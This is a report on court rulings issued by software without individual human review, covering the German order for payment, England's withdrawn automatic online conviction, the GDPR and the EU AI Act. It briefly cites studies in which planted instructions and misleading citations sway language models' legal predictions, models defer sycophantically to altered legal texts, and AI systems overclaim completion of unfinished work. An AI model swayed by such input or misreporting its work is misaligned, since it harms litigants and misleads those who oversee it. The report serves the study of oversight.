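# Automated court rulings without individual human review: is oversight of the system meaningful?

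## What does it mean for a court ruling to be made without a human?

An automated court ruling is a decision in a legal dispute that software produces, wholly or in part, and that binds the parties as a judge's decision would. Courts have long used computers to register claims, calculate fees and print orders. In some proceedings, a ruling now takes effect without anyone at the court looking at the case. Language models, the kind of artificial intelligence (AI) that processes and produces ordinary text, could extend this practice to disputes that require weighing evidence and giving reasons.

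When software rules on cases without human review, court staff still choose the software, test it, audit samples of its output, monitor the statistics and can switch it off. It is unclear how much this supervision helps a party whose own case nobody read.

### What a court does when it rules

In this report, "ruling" means any decision by a court or tribunal that settles a claim or charge by finding the facts, applying the law to them, giving reasons and binding the parties to the result.

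Finding facts involves giving them legal meaning as well as collecting them. A text message that reads "fine, go ahead" is a string of characters until a judge treats it as the acceptance of an offer. In *Anticipating legal protection under data- and code-driven normativity*, Duarte describes this as turning brute facts into legally relevant ones. In data-driven systems, facts instead become data points, and a mathematical function relates them to one another to make a prediction.

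Applying the law takes judgment too, because legal texts leave room for argument. Hildebrandt (2020), in *Code-Driven Law*, points to terms such as "reasonableness" and "foreseeability", whose meaning the parties can always contest. Because the text alone cannot settle such disputes, a court has to construct an interpretation, and so it must explain to the parties why it read the rule one way and not another. It must also end the argument, because on Hildebrandt's account of the rule of law, an independent court, rather than the legislature or the administration, has the last word on what the law means.

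A court ruling has legal effect. For example, it can turn a creditor's disputed bill into a debt that a bailiff can collect. A prediction of the outcome or a draft of the judgment has no such effect, however good it is.

### The test of full autonomy, and the "loop"

A ruling is fully autonomous if it takes legal effect without any person having examined or approved that case, whatever name appears at the bottom. A clerk who checks that the claimant paid the court fee has not examined the case, and neither has the programmer who wrote the software or the judge whose printed signature it adds to every order. A ruling that can be appealed may still be fully autonomous, because an appeal comes after the ruling is already binding. If a person approved the ruling, it is not fully autonomous, even if that person barely looked at the case. Any approval counts, though this may seem lenient, because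 an outsider can establish whether a court requires a person to sign far more easily than how carefully that person considered the case.

Engineers describe a person's role in an automated system by its position relative to a decision "loop". *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes the human as in the loop if the system takes no action without human approval, on the loop if the system acts independently while a person follows its status and gives guidance, and out of the loop if the system simply acts, perhaps after some initial instructions. Applied to courts, a human in the loop must approve each ruling before it takes effect. A human on the loop watches the system and can intervene or stop it, but does not approve each ruling. With the human out of the loop, no one watches the rulings or is ready to intervene.

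*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) restates the difference in terms of cause and effect. A person in the loop is a gate, because no decision comes out unless that person acts. A person on the loop is a switch, because decisions come out by default and the person can prevent or change them. A compulsory sign-off is a gate, "however routine". If the software instead sends out each order after 24 hours unless a clerk stops it, the clerk is a switch, although the two jobs may look much alike. When the person does nothing, no orders go out under the first arrangement and all of them go out under the second.

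Terms such as "on the loop" describe how a system is supervised, whereas the test of full autonomy applies to each ruling. If a supervisor on the loop reads a file before the order goes out, that ruling is not fully autonomous because a person has examined the case, but a thousand other orders that go out unread the same day are fully autonomous.

"On the loop" also covers two jobs that a litigant would probably see as different. A live monitor can stop a ruling before it takes effect, while someone who studies monthly totals can only improve future rulings, for instance by having the software adjusted. Baum and Laux distinguish the two by whether the person can act before the output takes effect, however long that takes, so a supervisor who reviews Monday's orders on Friday is still a live monitor if the court doesn't release them until Saturday. They add a third form of control, in which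 people set limits beforehand and revise them based on results. For example, a court could restrict its software to claims under 2,000 euros.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly the same distinction. "Real-time" oversight can halt or override a single output, while "systemic" oversight looks for patterns over many outputs and leads to redesign or retraining. Alongside systemic oversight, the paper places a compliance layer that enforces legal and contractual duties. System-level oversight of a court's software means supervising it through rules, tests, audits, statistics and the power to stop it. Most of this work cannot correct an individual ruling in time.

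Sources use these terms differently. Deputat (2025), in *Civil Justice in the Age of AI*, uses "on the loop" for software that drafts a complete decision which a judge must then approve or reject. This report calls that "in the loop" because the decision can't take effect without the judge's approval. The European Commission's expert group on AI, whose 2019 guidelines Deputat quotes, used "on the loop" to mean that humans intervene during a system's design and monitor its operation. *Humanwashing* (2026) criticises a typical definition of "human in the loop", which requires human input only "at some level", as "practically meaningless". A court's assurance that it keeps a human in the loop therefore means little unless we know what happens when that human does nothing.

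### One claim, four arrangements

In a hypothetical case, a plumber sues a customer over a 900-euro bill for a boiler repair. The customer replies that she paid 300 euros in cash on the day of the repair, and attaches a photograph of the receipt. The receipt is genuine, so the court should order her to pay 600 euros, but it orders her to pay 900.

Suppose first that a judge decides the case alone, with the bill, the reply and the photograph on file, and overlooks the photograph. The judge can still notice the mistake before signing the order, and having to write down why the customer still owes the full sum gives the judge another chance to look. After the ruling, the customer can notice the mistake, and a higher court can correct it if the law allows an appeal over 300 euros.

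If software instead drafts the order, with reasons, for a judge to sign, nothing happens to the customer until the judge signs, and the judge can correct the figure before it harms anyone. But the draft does not mention the receipt. To a judge who reads only the draft, the decision looks complete and orderly, and the judge would have to open the file to find what is missing. How often judges would do that depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. Once the judge has signed, the customer's remedies are the same as before.

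In the next arrangement, the orders go out automatically while a court officer watches a screen and can hold any of them. The officer could save the customer 300 euros by holding this one. But an order for 900 euros on a claim for 900 euros looks very ordinary, so the officer has no particular reason to open the file unless the software flags attachments it could not process. An officer who receives only monthly totals cannot hold the order at all. A rise in awards of the full amount might lead to a repair after some months, which would help later defendants, but it would help this customer only if the court also reviewed its old cases.

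In the final case, the software rules with nobody watching, so no one at the court can notice the error or stop the order. The customer can notice the error if she reads the order and understands that it doesn't account for her receipt. To undo the order, she has to object or appeal, and if her objection goes to a judge, that judge is the first person to examine the case. If she misses the deadline, the order stands and the court records the claim as resolved in its statistics.

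The customer could notice the error in all four versions. The fewer people who read the file, the more depends on her doing so.

### Fixed rules and language models

So far the software has been a black box, and what is inside it affects who can find the error.

Fixed-rule software follows "if this, then that" instructions that programmers wrote beforehand. Hildebrandt writes that the effect of turning law into code is "to fold enactment, interpretation and application into one stroke". Whoever writes the code decides what the law means for every future case, and has to foresee them all. In the plumber's case, the court's online form might have a box for payments already made, which the customer might leave empty and describe the cash payment under "comments" instead. The program would find the box empty and order the customer to pay 900 euros, and it would treat every other defendant who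 filled in the form that way the same.

A British court form shows how such an error spreads and how people can trace it. Divorcing couples disclose their finances on Form E, and its online version had an automatic calculator that failed to deduct certain liabilities from a person's assets. The form was not a ruling, but courts relied on it as evidence. *Family Justice*, a minister's statement to Parliament (Vara, 2016), reported that the faulty formula was online from April 2011 to January 2012 and again from April 2014 to mid-December 2015. Court staff checked 36,527 files and found wrong totals in 3,638, of which 2,235 belonged to closed cases. They flagged the live cases to the courts. The minister had them write to the parties in the closed cases, who could apply without a fee to have their orders changed. Vara added that the form was only part of the evidence and that the error would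 not necessarily have affected an outcome. According to The Independent's *Divorce error on form caused by UK Government software glitch*, Nicola Matheson-Durrant, who worked outside the court service at a family law clinic in Ascot, discovered the error when she noticed something wrong in a client's figures. Because the calculator made the same mistake across cases, court staff could then find the other people affected.

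Language models do not offer this uniformity. They generate text from patterns learned in training, which Carnat, in *Automation as Delegation of Power*, contrasts with traditional systems that choose among predefined responses. The best-known hazard is output that is fluent and plausible but false. A model might correctly account for a hundred receipts and then falsely state, in fluent legal prose, that the next one has the wrong date.

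An automated system may also give a different answer to the same case on another day. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) drew 500 questions from real two-party cases and asked leading models each question more than once in identical wording. The models sometimes changed which party they said should win, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. Those models date from the GPT-4o period. More recent evidence is mixed, and none of it comes from legal disputes. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 classified 774 incomplete pieces of work by other AI systems by whether each system had admitted the work was incomplete. Over eight repeats, it gave the same verdict every time for 91.1% of them. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), a model judged which of two answers was better, and 21.2%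 of the individual outcomes changed on an identical rerun, although the overall score moved by only 0.5 to 1.2 points.

Neither figure is an estimate of how often courts err. But the gap between the individual outcomes and the overall score shows that supervisors who check only totals can miss errors, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. If fifty claimants wrongly win and fifty wrongly lose, the share of claimants who win stays the same.

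Giving the same ruling on identical input would not be enough, because parties choose how to present their claims. *Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) added legally irrelevant material to Chinese criminal cases, including misleading references, emotional framing and planted instructions. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since superseded, kept its original prediction in fewer than 6% of the altered cases. Where offences were easily confused, such as theft and fraud, it picked exactly the right provisions 58.57% of the time.

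Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, gave models EU legal texts with subtly altered dates, scope or hierarchy. The prompt allowed the models to discount misleading material, but they tended to rely on it, and the larger ones did so more. Most of the models tested were small or already dated, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current systems. Fixed-rule software mostly lacks this weakness. If the plumber adds an official-looking citation saying that cash receipts prove nothing, it won't affect a program that checks boxes, but it may affect a language model.

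Developers can combine the two kinds of software. Chen and colleagues built LexGuard, in which language models extract the facts and propose statutes, and a logic program then checks whether the facts meet each statute's conditions. Exact selection among easily confused provisions rose to 88.71%, though about half of the attacks still succeeded. The combination keeps a weakness from each kind of software. If the language model gets a fact wrong, the logic program applies the rules correctly to the wrong fact, and formal rules cannot adequately express provisions that legislators left vague on purpose.

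A supervisor who finds one wrong order from fixed-rule software can search for all the others like it. But a language model that misreads one defendant's receipt may have read the next defendant's correctly, so the supervisor has to reread files, or run them again, to learn how many other orders are wrong.

### When oversight is meaningful

In this report, oversight is meaningful when the people who exercise it can notice a wrong result, have the power to change it, and have the time and motive to do so. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) give the fullest statement of such conditions in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, where they treat "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms. They take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and conclude that a person needs causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions to achieve it.

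Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference. Someone who can only observe lacks it, and so does someone who has only what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. A court officer who can report faults to the software's supplier but cannot put an order on hold has no causal power over the plumber's case.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and which action would prevent it. This knowledge need not be perfect, but an officer who sees amounts and claim numbers, and never the attachments, does not know enough to protect the customer.

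Self-control means being able to decide on a course of action and follow it through, which includes staying attentive. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, which is so dull that a normal person cannot keep their mind from wandering. Overseeing two thousand routine debt orders a day might also make a person's mind wander.

Having fitting intentions means wanting to do the job properly. An officer whose superiors reward a shrinking backlog has a reason to leave orders alone. Sterz and colleagues note that even a duty to explain oneself can backfire, because a person who has to file a report after every override may let doubtful outputs pass.

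All four conditions have to hold. An alert and conscientious officer with full access to the files and no power to act on them is a well-informed spectator. Each condition is nevertheless a matter of degree, and how much of it suffices depends on the context. It depends on the risk as well. Give the officer a dashboard of totals and a switch that stops the whole system. If a faulty update doubles every award overnight, that officer can see it and stop it, and meets all four conditions. Against the 300-euro error in the plumber's case the same officer, at the same desk, is close to useless, because the totals do not reveal it and the only remedy to hand would hold up thousands of correct orders. Whether supervision of a system is meaningful therefore has no answer until someone says which errors it is supposed to catch. (Other accounts start elsewhere, among them the "tracking and tracing"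 conditions for meaningful human control.)

A human signature on every ruling does not guarantee meaningful oversight. Baum and Laux argue that a person "in the loop" who must approve each decision, but does so without real judgment, oversees nothing, and that a well-prepared monitor "on the loop" may protect people better. Deputat disagrees when it comes to courts. She argues that the constitution makes a judge an active participant in the case, and that a passive supervisory role puts the guarantees of a fair trial at risk. They disagree partly because Baum and Laux are asking what reduces harm, while Deputat is asking who may exercise judicial power. A court could therefore satisfy one side completely and still fail the other.

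### Accountability and legitimacy

Accountability exists when an identifiable person or body must explain a decision to someone entitled to ask, and can face consequences for it. If the customer asks why her receipt did not count, a specific person or body must answer her. Accountability is closely linked to oversight because, according to Sterz and colleagues, a person is morally responsible only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that create an illusion of control, in which people carry the responsibility for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

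Legitimacy is a ruling's rightful claim to be obeyed, which is different from whether people accept it. The customer may pay the 900 euros without complaint because a lawyer would cost more, and the plumber may be furious at a legitimate order for 600.

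## Which rulings are issued today without a person reviewing them?

Estonia's "robot judge", the most widely reported automated court, does not exist. Wired wrote in March 2019 that Estonia was designing one, and other outlets repeated the story. According to Legal Cheek's *Baltic nation’s justice officials call on services of 28-year-old AI whizz*, the system would analyse the parties' documents and decide claims of less than €7,000, and its decisions could be appealed to a human judge. Tangermann, in *Estonia is Building a “Robot Judge” to Help Clear Legal Backlog*, also relied on Wired and wrote that the justice ministry was "officially" designing the system.

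Almost three years later, the Estonian Ministry of Justice called the Wired article misleading in *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022) and said that the Estonian public sector had never had such a project "or even an ambition" for one. The ministry was using machine learning to transcribe hearings and anonymise court decisions. It also planned to automate the order for payment, a fast court procedure in which a money claim becomes enforceable unless the debtor objects.

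Germany has automated the procedure for issuing orders for payment since 1982. The court issues the order on the creditor's word and waits to see whether the debtor disagrees. It does not have to read documents or decide who is right, both of which the robot judge described in news reports would have done.

### The German order for payment

*Die maschinelle Bearbeitung der gerichtlichen Mahnverfahren* (2021), a brochure by the justice administrations of the German states, describes the steps. The plumber with the 900-euro bill would start with an online form. He enters names and addresses, the invoice date, the sum and any interest, and picks the type of claim from a numbered catalogue, where work by a tradesman is number 8. He also declares that he has done the work, if payment depends on it. The form has no room for anything else. The brochure tells applicants not to attach receipts or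 reminder letters, because the court would have to return them unexamined.

Software then checks every application for completeness, admissibility and, as far as the application alone allows, correctness. The common faults are mostly clerical, such as a postcode that does not match the town, a company listed without its legal form, or the wrong court named for a later trial. A few are legal, such as an interest rate above the permitted maximum on a consumer loan. If the software finds a fault, the court writes to the applicant and holds the case until it receives an answer.

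The software does not check whether the customer owes the money. According to the FIM-Portal, an official German catalogue of public services, the court leaves that check to whoever receives the order.

An application that passes becomes an order, usually on the day it arrives or the next working day. Germany's state justice administrations warn that creditors will hardly have time to withdraw an application. The order bears the court's seal and a printed note that it is valid without a signature. The debtor receives it by formal delivery, with an objection form enclosed.

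The customer now has two weeks to pay or object. If she objects, the dispute can go to an ordinary court, where a judge would hear about her 300 euros in cash. If she does nothing, the plumber can apply for an enforcement order. He must state in the application whether she has paid anything, and the court calculates and adds the costs. Once he has paid the court fees, the court issues the order. It has the force of a default judgment, which a court gives against a defendant who fails to respond, and a bailiff can enforce it. The customer has another two weeks from its delivery to object.

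In the earlier version of this case, the receipt was on file, and a judge or a program could overlook it. The German procedure does not allow the receipt to be filed, so the court can learn about the 300 euros only from the plumber, if he is honest on his form, or from the customer, after the order is issued.

### When a court officer steps in

The German software holds some orders for a person to check. The state justice administrations (Justizverwaltungen der Bundesländer) describe preset limits that flag, for example, sums well above the average, which the court may not award without further checking. Under German law, a *Rechtspfleger*, a judicial officer with legal training who is not a judge, normally does this checking. Some cases leave the automated process entirely, including those in which the order must be sent to a debtor abroad.

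These limits are an example of Baum and Laux's third form of control, which people set beforehand. They catch unusual claims but miss false ones that look ordinary. For example, the software would not stop a creditor who invents an ordinary debt of 900 euros.

Some court staff handle applications without examining them. A clerk needs about seven minutes to type in a paper application, according to *Modernisierung Online-Mahnverfahren* (2024), a report by Baden-Württemberg's statistical office (Statistisches Landesamt). The clerk sees every figure in the case, but neither typing it in nor checking that the claimant has paid the fee counts as examining the claim.

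A German order is not fully autonomous if an officer looks into the claim because it exceeded a limit. But when a claim passes all the checks, nothing in the procedure requires a person to examine or approve it, so the resulting order is fully autonomous. The same holds for the enforcement order, which matters most to the debtor because a bailiff cannot act on the first order alone.

An enforcement order counts as a ruling because it settles the claim and binds the parties as a judgment would. A debtor who misses both deadlines is in much the same position as one who lost at trial. Someone might still object to calling it a ruling, since the court finds no facts and gives no reasoning beyond a catalogue number and a sum. The court omits most of the work of judging on the assumption that nobody disputes the claim.

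### How many orders, and how many objections

North Rhine-Westphalia, the most populous German state, received 1,802,138 order-for-payment cases in 2025, according to JM NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Mahnsachen vor den Amtsgerichten* (2026), the caseload statistics of its justice ministry. Two courts, in Hagen and Euskirchen, share these cases, which amount to about 7,200 per working day. The number had fallen to 1,272,211 in 2021 and has risen every year since. Cases are assigned to the creditor's home state, not the debtor's, so a state with many large creditors will have more of them.

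The local courts handle these applications whatever the amount of the claim, according to the European e-Justice Portal, the European Union's guide to national court procedures. The claim only has to be for a definite sum of money.

Private individuals file few of the claims. Of about 337,000 applications in Baden-Württemberg in 2023, the Statistisches Landesamt Baden-Württemberg attributes some 15,000 to citizens, 195,000 to companies and 112,000 to lawyers and debt collectors, with public authorities making up the rest. Most applicants send their data straight from their own software. The online form also helps applicants by pointing out errors as they type, and the court queries applications made this way much less often than paper ones. Creditors thus learn from the checks how to pass them, while the debtor takes no part at this stage.

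The published figures give only a rough upper bound on how often debtors use their right to stop the procedure by objecting. The court in Stuttgart, where the automated procedure began, has completed about 30 million cases since 1982 and issued more than 20 million enforcement orders, on average 42 days after the application. So about two cases in three ended with an enforceable order. The remaining third includes cases in which the debtor objected or paid, the creditor withdrew, or the order never reached anyone, so objections at the first stage probably account for well under a third of all cases.

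A low objection rate would not prove that the claims were sound. The software cannot distinguish debtors who stay silent because they owe the money from those who do so because they have moved house, do not understand the letter or fear the cost of a trial.

Three groups supervise the system. An office at the justice ministry in Stuttgart coordinates the procedure for all the states, a technical centre at the city's higher regional court writes the programs, and a support unit works from the court in Hagen. The people in these groups can change a rule for the whole country, but their jobs don't require them to know about any individual case.

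### Austria and Latvia

Austria has had an automated order for payment since the 1980s, and it is compulsory for money claims of up to 75,000 euros. The German procedure requires two orders, but the Austrian one requires only one, which becomes enforceable if the debtor does not object within four weeks. An Austrian debtor who overlooks that letter gets no second order to alert her. A computer processes and prints the order, but Austrian law entrusts the decision to a judicial officer. Whether the order is fully autonomous depends on whether the officer has to approve every claim or only those that the software sets aside.

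Latvia has planned to go further and issue orders for payment without a person making the decision. This happens in Germany as a by-product of automation, but Latvia would explicitly design the procedure that way.

### Automatic convictions in England and Wales

The UK Parliament legislated for criminal convictions without a magistrate in the Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022, which inserted new sections into the *Magistrates' Courts Act 1980*. It did so even though criminal charges seem less suited to rulings without individual review, since a conviction carries blame as well as a financial penalty.

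The procedure begins when a prosecutor serves an adult or a company with a written charge and a notice offering the automatic option. Under the statute, an accused who accepts the option "is convicted of the offence by virtue of accepting" it. Nobody weighs evidence or chooses a sentence, because regulations fix the penalty beforehand. The option is available only for minor offences that do not carry a prison sentence and are named in regulations approved by both Houses of Parliament.

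In December 2023 the government put forward draft regulations covering the first three offences. The Ministry of Justice's *Explanatory Memorandum* lists them as travelling by train without a valid ticket, travelling by tram without a valid ticket, and fishing without a rod licence. It explains that the government chose them because the cases are simple and numerous, and because past sentences supply enough data to set a standard penalty. A train passenger would have paid at most £102.40, made up of a £66 fine, a surcharge of 40% of the fine, and up to £10 in compensation.

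The option was for people who pleaded guilty and had no mitigating circumstances. They could still choose a hearing, or the existing single justice procedure, in which one magistrate decides on the papers. A short cooling-off period would have let them take back their agreement. When an earlier government consulted on the idea in 2016, most respondents agreed with it. A fifth disagreed, and some objected to the lack of a judge or felt that defendants should "have their day in court".

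The Ministry of Justice planned to supervise the system by publishing the number of eligible cases, offers, acceptances and changes of mind during the cooling-off period, and to review the procedure within two years with a view to adding offences. The published figures would not have shown whether the people who accepted were guilty. For example, a passenger might board without a ticket because the station's only machine is broken, not know that this might be a defence, and accept the penalty to be done with it. The ministry would count this case as an acceptance. It also meant to collect feedback from users, which might bring such a case to light, but only if the passenger later learned of the defence and complained.

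Courts have not used automatic online conviction. *The Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022 (Commencement No. 4) Regulations 2023* brought the power to convict automatically into force in November 2023. But the government withdrew the draft regulations on 23 January 2024, and the UK Parliament's official record of them, *Magistrates’ Courts Act 1980 (Automatic Online Conviction and Standard Statutory Penalty)* (2023), lists them as unable to become law. No replacement appears to have followed, so there is no offence to which a court can apply the power.

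People still decide the minor cases that would have gone to the software. In *Prosecutions*, a written answer, justice minister Levitt (2025) confirmed that a single magistrate decides each case under the single justice procedure, in private and with a legal adviser's support. She also acknowledged that some train operators had used the procedure to prosecute offences under an 1889 railway act, so magistrates had been deciding cases that the procedure does not cover. The mistake came to light in 2024. Software that checks each charge against a list of permitted offences could have rejected these cases, if the prosecutor had labelled the charge correctly.

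### Where a person still signs

Other systems are reputed to rule by machine, but a person is involved at some point between the software's output and the result. The hardest to classify is e-Court, a private Dutch arbitration company that used software to produce awards on unpaid bills, many of them for health insurers. Arbitration is a private procedure that binds the parties because they have agreed to it, and in these cases the agreement was usually a clause in the insurer's standard terms.

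Dutch law requires an arbitrator to sign an award, and a creditor who wants to enforce it needs permission from a state court judge. Formally, then, two people stood between e-Court's software and the bailiff. It is unclear how much either of them reviewed, since a judge who gives permission to enforce an award does not retry the case. In early 2018, amid criticism that the procedure protected debtors poorly, the state courts put e-Court's requests on hold. Its debt business stalled because its automated awards still needed a court to enforce them.

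The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large private provider of arbitration, introduced what it calls an AI arbitrator in November 2025, at first for construction disputes that the parties agree to have decided on documents alone. According to the AAA, the software analyses the submissions and drafts an award, but a human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it where necessary and issues it, so the awards are not fully autonomous.

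The Los Angeles County Superior Court has piloted Learned Hand, a product for judges from an American company of the same name. It uses language models to go through filings and prepare drafts, but the judge still makes the ruling. Chinese courts use such tools more extensively in everyday work. In 2024, the Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court introduced a system based on a language model that assists judges from case registration to the draft judgment. China's Supreme People's Court had already told lower courts in 2022 that AI may support judges but may not decide in their place.

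All three systems do harder work than the German software because they deal with disputed facts and produce reasons in ordinary language.

### What the autonomous cases have in common

Only the German order for payment clearly produces fully autonomous rulings in large numbers today. The British automatic conviction would too if it applied to any offences. Both require only a payment, which is a fixed sum named by the creditor in Germany and a penalty set by regulations in Britain. Neither requires anyone to choose between two accounts of what happened, because a case leaves the German procedure if the debtor objects, and the British one is only for people who plead guilty. Both also let people opt out, by objecting in Germany or during the cooling-off period in the British plan.

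A German debtor who never opens the letter ends up with an enforceable order against her, whereas a British passenger who does the same has not accepted anything, so the case goes to a magistrate. The British procedure therefore affects only people who have done something to bring the ruling about, while the German one also affects people who may not know that a case exists. An order for payment can be issued without contested evidence partly because the procedure assumes that a debtor who doesn't reply isn't disputing the claim.

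Neither procedure relies on a language model to decide. The German software checks an application against preset rules and limits, as it did long before language models existed, and the British penalty would follow from the offence and the plea. Courts in Los Angeles and Shenzhen and arbitrators at the AAA use language models for disputed cases, but a person still has to approve the result.

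## Does the law allow a ruling that no person has reviewed?

German law explicitly allows rulings that no person has reviewed. Section 689 of the code of civil procedure permits courts to process orders for payment by machine, and section 703b lets the court's seal replace a signature. Most newer rules on AI in courts tend to oppose such rulings, and some require a person to decide every case. But several of these rules are drafts or guidance, and others do not apply to simple software or are hard to enforce against a court.

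### Solely automated decisions under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has restricted automated decisions since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. In the plumber's case, software uses the customer's name, address and alleged debt to produce an order to pay 900 euros. The order has legal effects, so Article 22 applies if nobody at the court examines the claim. As Deputat notes, the right belongs only to natural persons, so a company that received the same order could not rely on it.

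The article is worded as a right but works as a ban. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, calls it a "general ban" with exceptions listed in law. The EU's Court of Justice also reads it as a prohibition, which applies even if the person affected never complains. Two of the three exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract or that the person has explicitly consented to, and neither fits a debtor who is being sued. The third covers decisions that EU or national law authorises, if that law also lays down "suitable measures" to protect the person's rights.

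The German code supplies the authorisation, but it is less clear what measures are suitable. For decisions based on contract or consent, Article 22(3) sets a minimum: the person can have a human intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. Deputat describes this right as covering any fully automated decision, but the paragraph refers only to the contract and consent exceptions. Where a statute authorises the decision, the legislature chooses the safeguards. Recital 71 of the GDPR recommends human intervention as one of them. (Criminal courts come under a separate directive, which does require the authorising law to provide at least a right to human intervention.)

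Article 22 does not require anyone to examine each claim before a payment order goes out, provided that a statute authorises the procedure and protects the people it affects. In Germany the main safeguard is the debtor's right to object. But the Court of Justice has held, in cases on consumer payment orders, that courts must sometimes check the contract for unfair terms on their own initiative.

A signature may not be enough to avoid Article 22, because the Court of Justice gave "decision" a broad meaning in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a bank refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA for details of the score. SCHUFA gave only a general outline of its method and argued that the banks made the decisions. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision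 if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not have obtained an explanation, since the bank was unable to give one and SCHUFA would not have been required to.

A judge who signs whatever figure the software proposes is in much the same position as the bank in SCHUFA. The ruling would not be fully autonomous, but on the reasoning in that judgment the software's figure could still be a solely automated decision. SCHUFA concerned a private lender that bought a score from another company, so it may not extend to a judge who uses the court's own software.

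The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, reported that an early compromise text in the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, appeared to drop that change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed position on 21 October 2026, and White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that negotiations between the EU institutions would follow. For now the existing article applies. The reform would matter less to courts than to companies, because a national parliament can already authorise a court's automated decisions by statute.

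### Who can enforce the GDPR against a court

Data protection authorities normally enforce the GDPR, and they can investigate an organisation without waiting for a complaint. But under Article 55(3), they cannot supervise "courts acting in their judicial capacity". This is meant to protect judicial independence, since an authority outside the judiciary could influence the result of a pending case if it could demand the file and order the court to handle the case differently.

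In 2022, the Court of Justice read this exclusion broadly in a Dutch case, holding that a court was acting in a judicial capacity even when it let a journalist see documents from a case file. Issuing an order for payment is much closer to the core of a court's work, so a data protection authority would very probably have no power to supervise it.

The court must still obey Article 22, but a debtor who thinks her order breaches it must raise this in an objection or an appeal, or complain to a supervisory body within the judiciary, if there is one. She can do this only if she knows that software made the order. An outside authority could have checked a thousand orders for a pattern, which no single debtor can do. Article 55(3) protects judges from interference, but it also removes one of the few outside bodies equipped to supervise the whole system.

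The EU's AI Act of 2024 partly fills this gap. Member states must put either their data protection authority or a similarly independent body in charge of checking high-risk AI systems used in the administration of justice. These authorities inspect the software as a product and may not interfere with judicial activity. Even if they found that a system misreads receipts, they could not change the order in the customer's case.

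### The AI Act

The AI Act does not ban rulings by software. It lists certain uses as high-risk and attaches duties to them. The list, as reproduced by Springlex, includes systems that courts use "to assist a judicial authority" in researching and interpreting facts and law, and in applying the law to "a concrete set of facts".

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) classified as high-risk an AI system that generates decisions in small claims, or orders for payment, from structured data and legal templates, but not one that only checks whether someone has paid the court fee. A system that sorts incoming claims by type can be exempt, unless it also recommends whether a claim is admissible, beyond purely technical checks. A supplier cannot avoid the high-risk classification by adding a human reviewer, because the classification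 depends on the system's purpose. Human oversight is one of the duties that follow from that classification.

One could argue that a system that replaces the judge does not "assist" the judge and so falls outside the list. That reading would exempt the most autonomous systems from duties that apply to drafting tools. The Commission evidently reads the list differently, since its example covers "(draft) decisions", and the brackets suggest that final decisions are included too. But the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not final, and they acknowledge that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

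The Act's clearest statement against automated rulings is in recital 61, which says that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". Deputat concludes that the Act in effect prohibits making AI the sole decision-maker in any court proceeding, but a recital alone cannot establish that prohibition. Recitals set out the reasons for a law. They are not binding on their own, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains, but courts use them to interpret the articles. If an article is ambiguous about how closely people must supervise a court's software, a judge could use recital 61 to justify the stricter reading, but not to add an item to Article 5's list of banned practices, which does not mention court rulings.

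Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the binding rule on oversight, requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, override or reverse an output, and stop the system. They do not have to approve each output. The legislature did write such a requirement for remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but it wrote nothing similar for courts.

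A human on the loop could therefore satisfy the wording of Article 14. A court officer who watches orders on a screen and can hold any of them has a fair chance of meeting it. An officer who receives only monthly totals probably does not meet it, because they cannot tell which orders are wrong and so cannot reverse them.

Having a judge review every case would not be enough to ensure meaningful oversight either. A court that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and the obvious candidates are the judges who use it. *Judges-in-the-loop* examines an arrangement in which a judge reviews each output and decides whether to follow it, and concludes that oversight is too big a task for those judges alone. A judge who can tell that one draft is wrong may still be badly placed to discover that the system makes the same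 mistake in every tenth case.

### Old software and late deadlines

Perhaps none of these duties applies to the German order-for-payment software, which issues most of today's fully autonomous rulings. The AI Act defines an AI system as one that "infers" from its input how to generate outputs, and Recital 12 excludes systems that automatically execute rules defined only by people. The German software seems to fit that exclusion. If its programmers added a language model to look for suspicious claims, at least that part could come under the Act.

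The distinction between AI and other software is hard to defend from the debtor's point of view, because she gets the same order either way. EU legislators avoided it in the 2025 amendments to the directive on out-of-court consumer disputes. Under these amendments, the parties must be told when a dispute body uses automated means in its decision-making, and they can ask for a human to review the outcome. According to the European Commission's draft, these rights also cover technology that does not count as AI.

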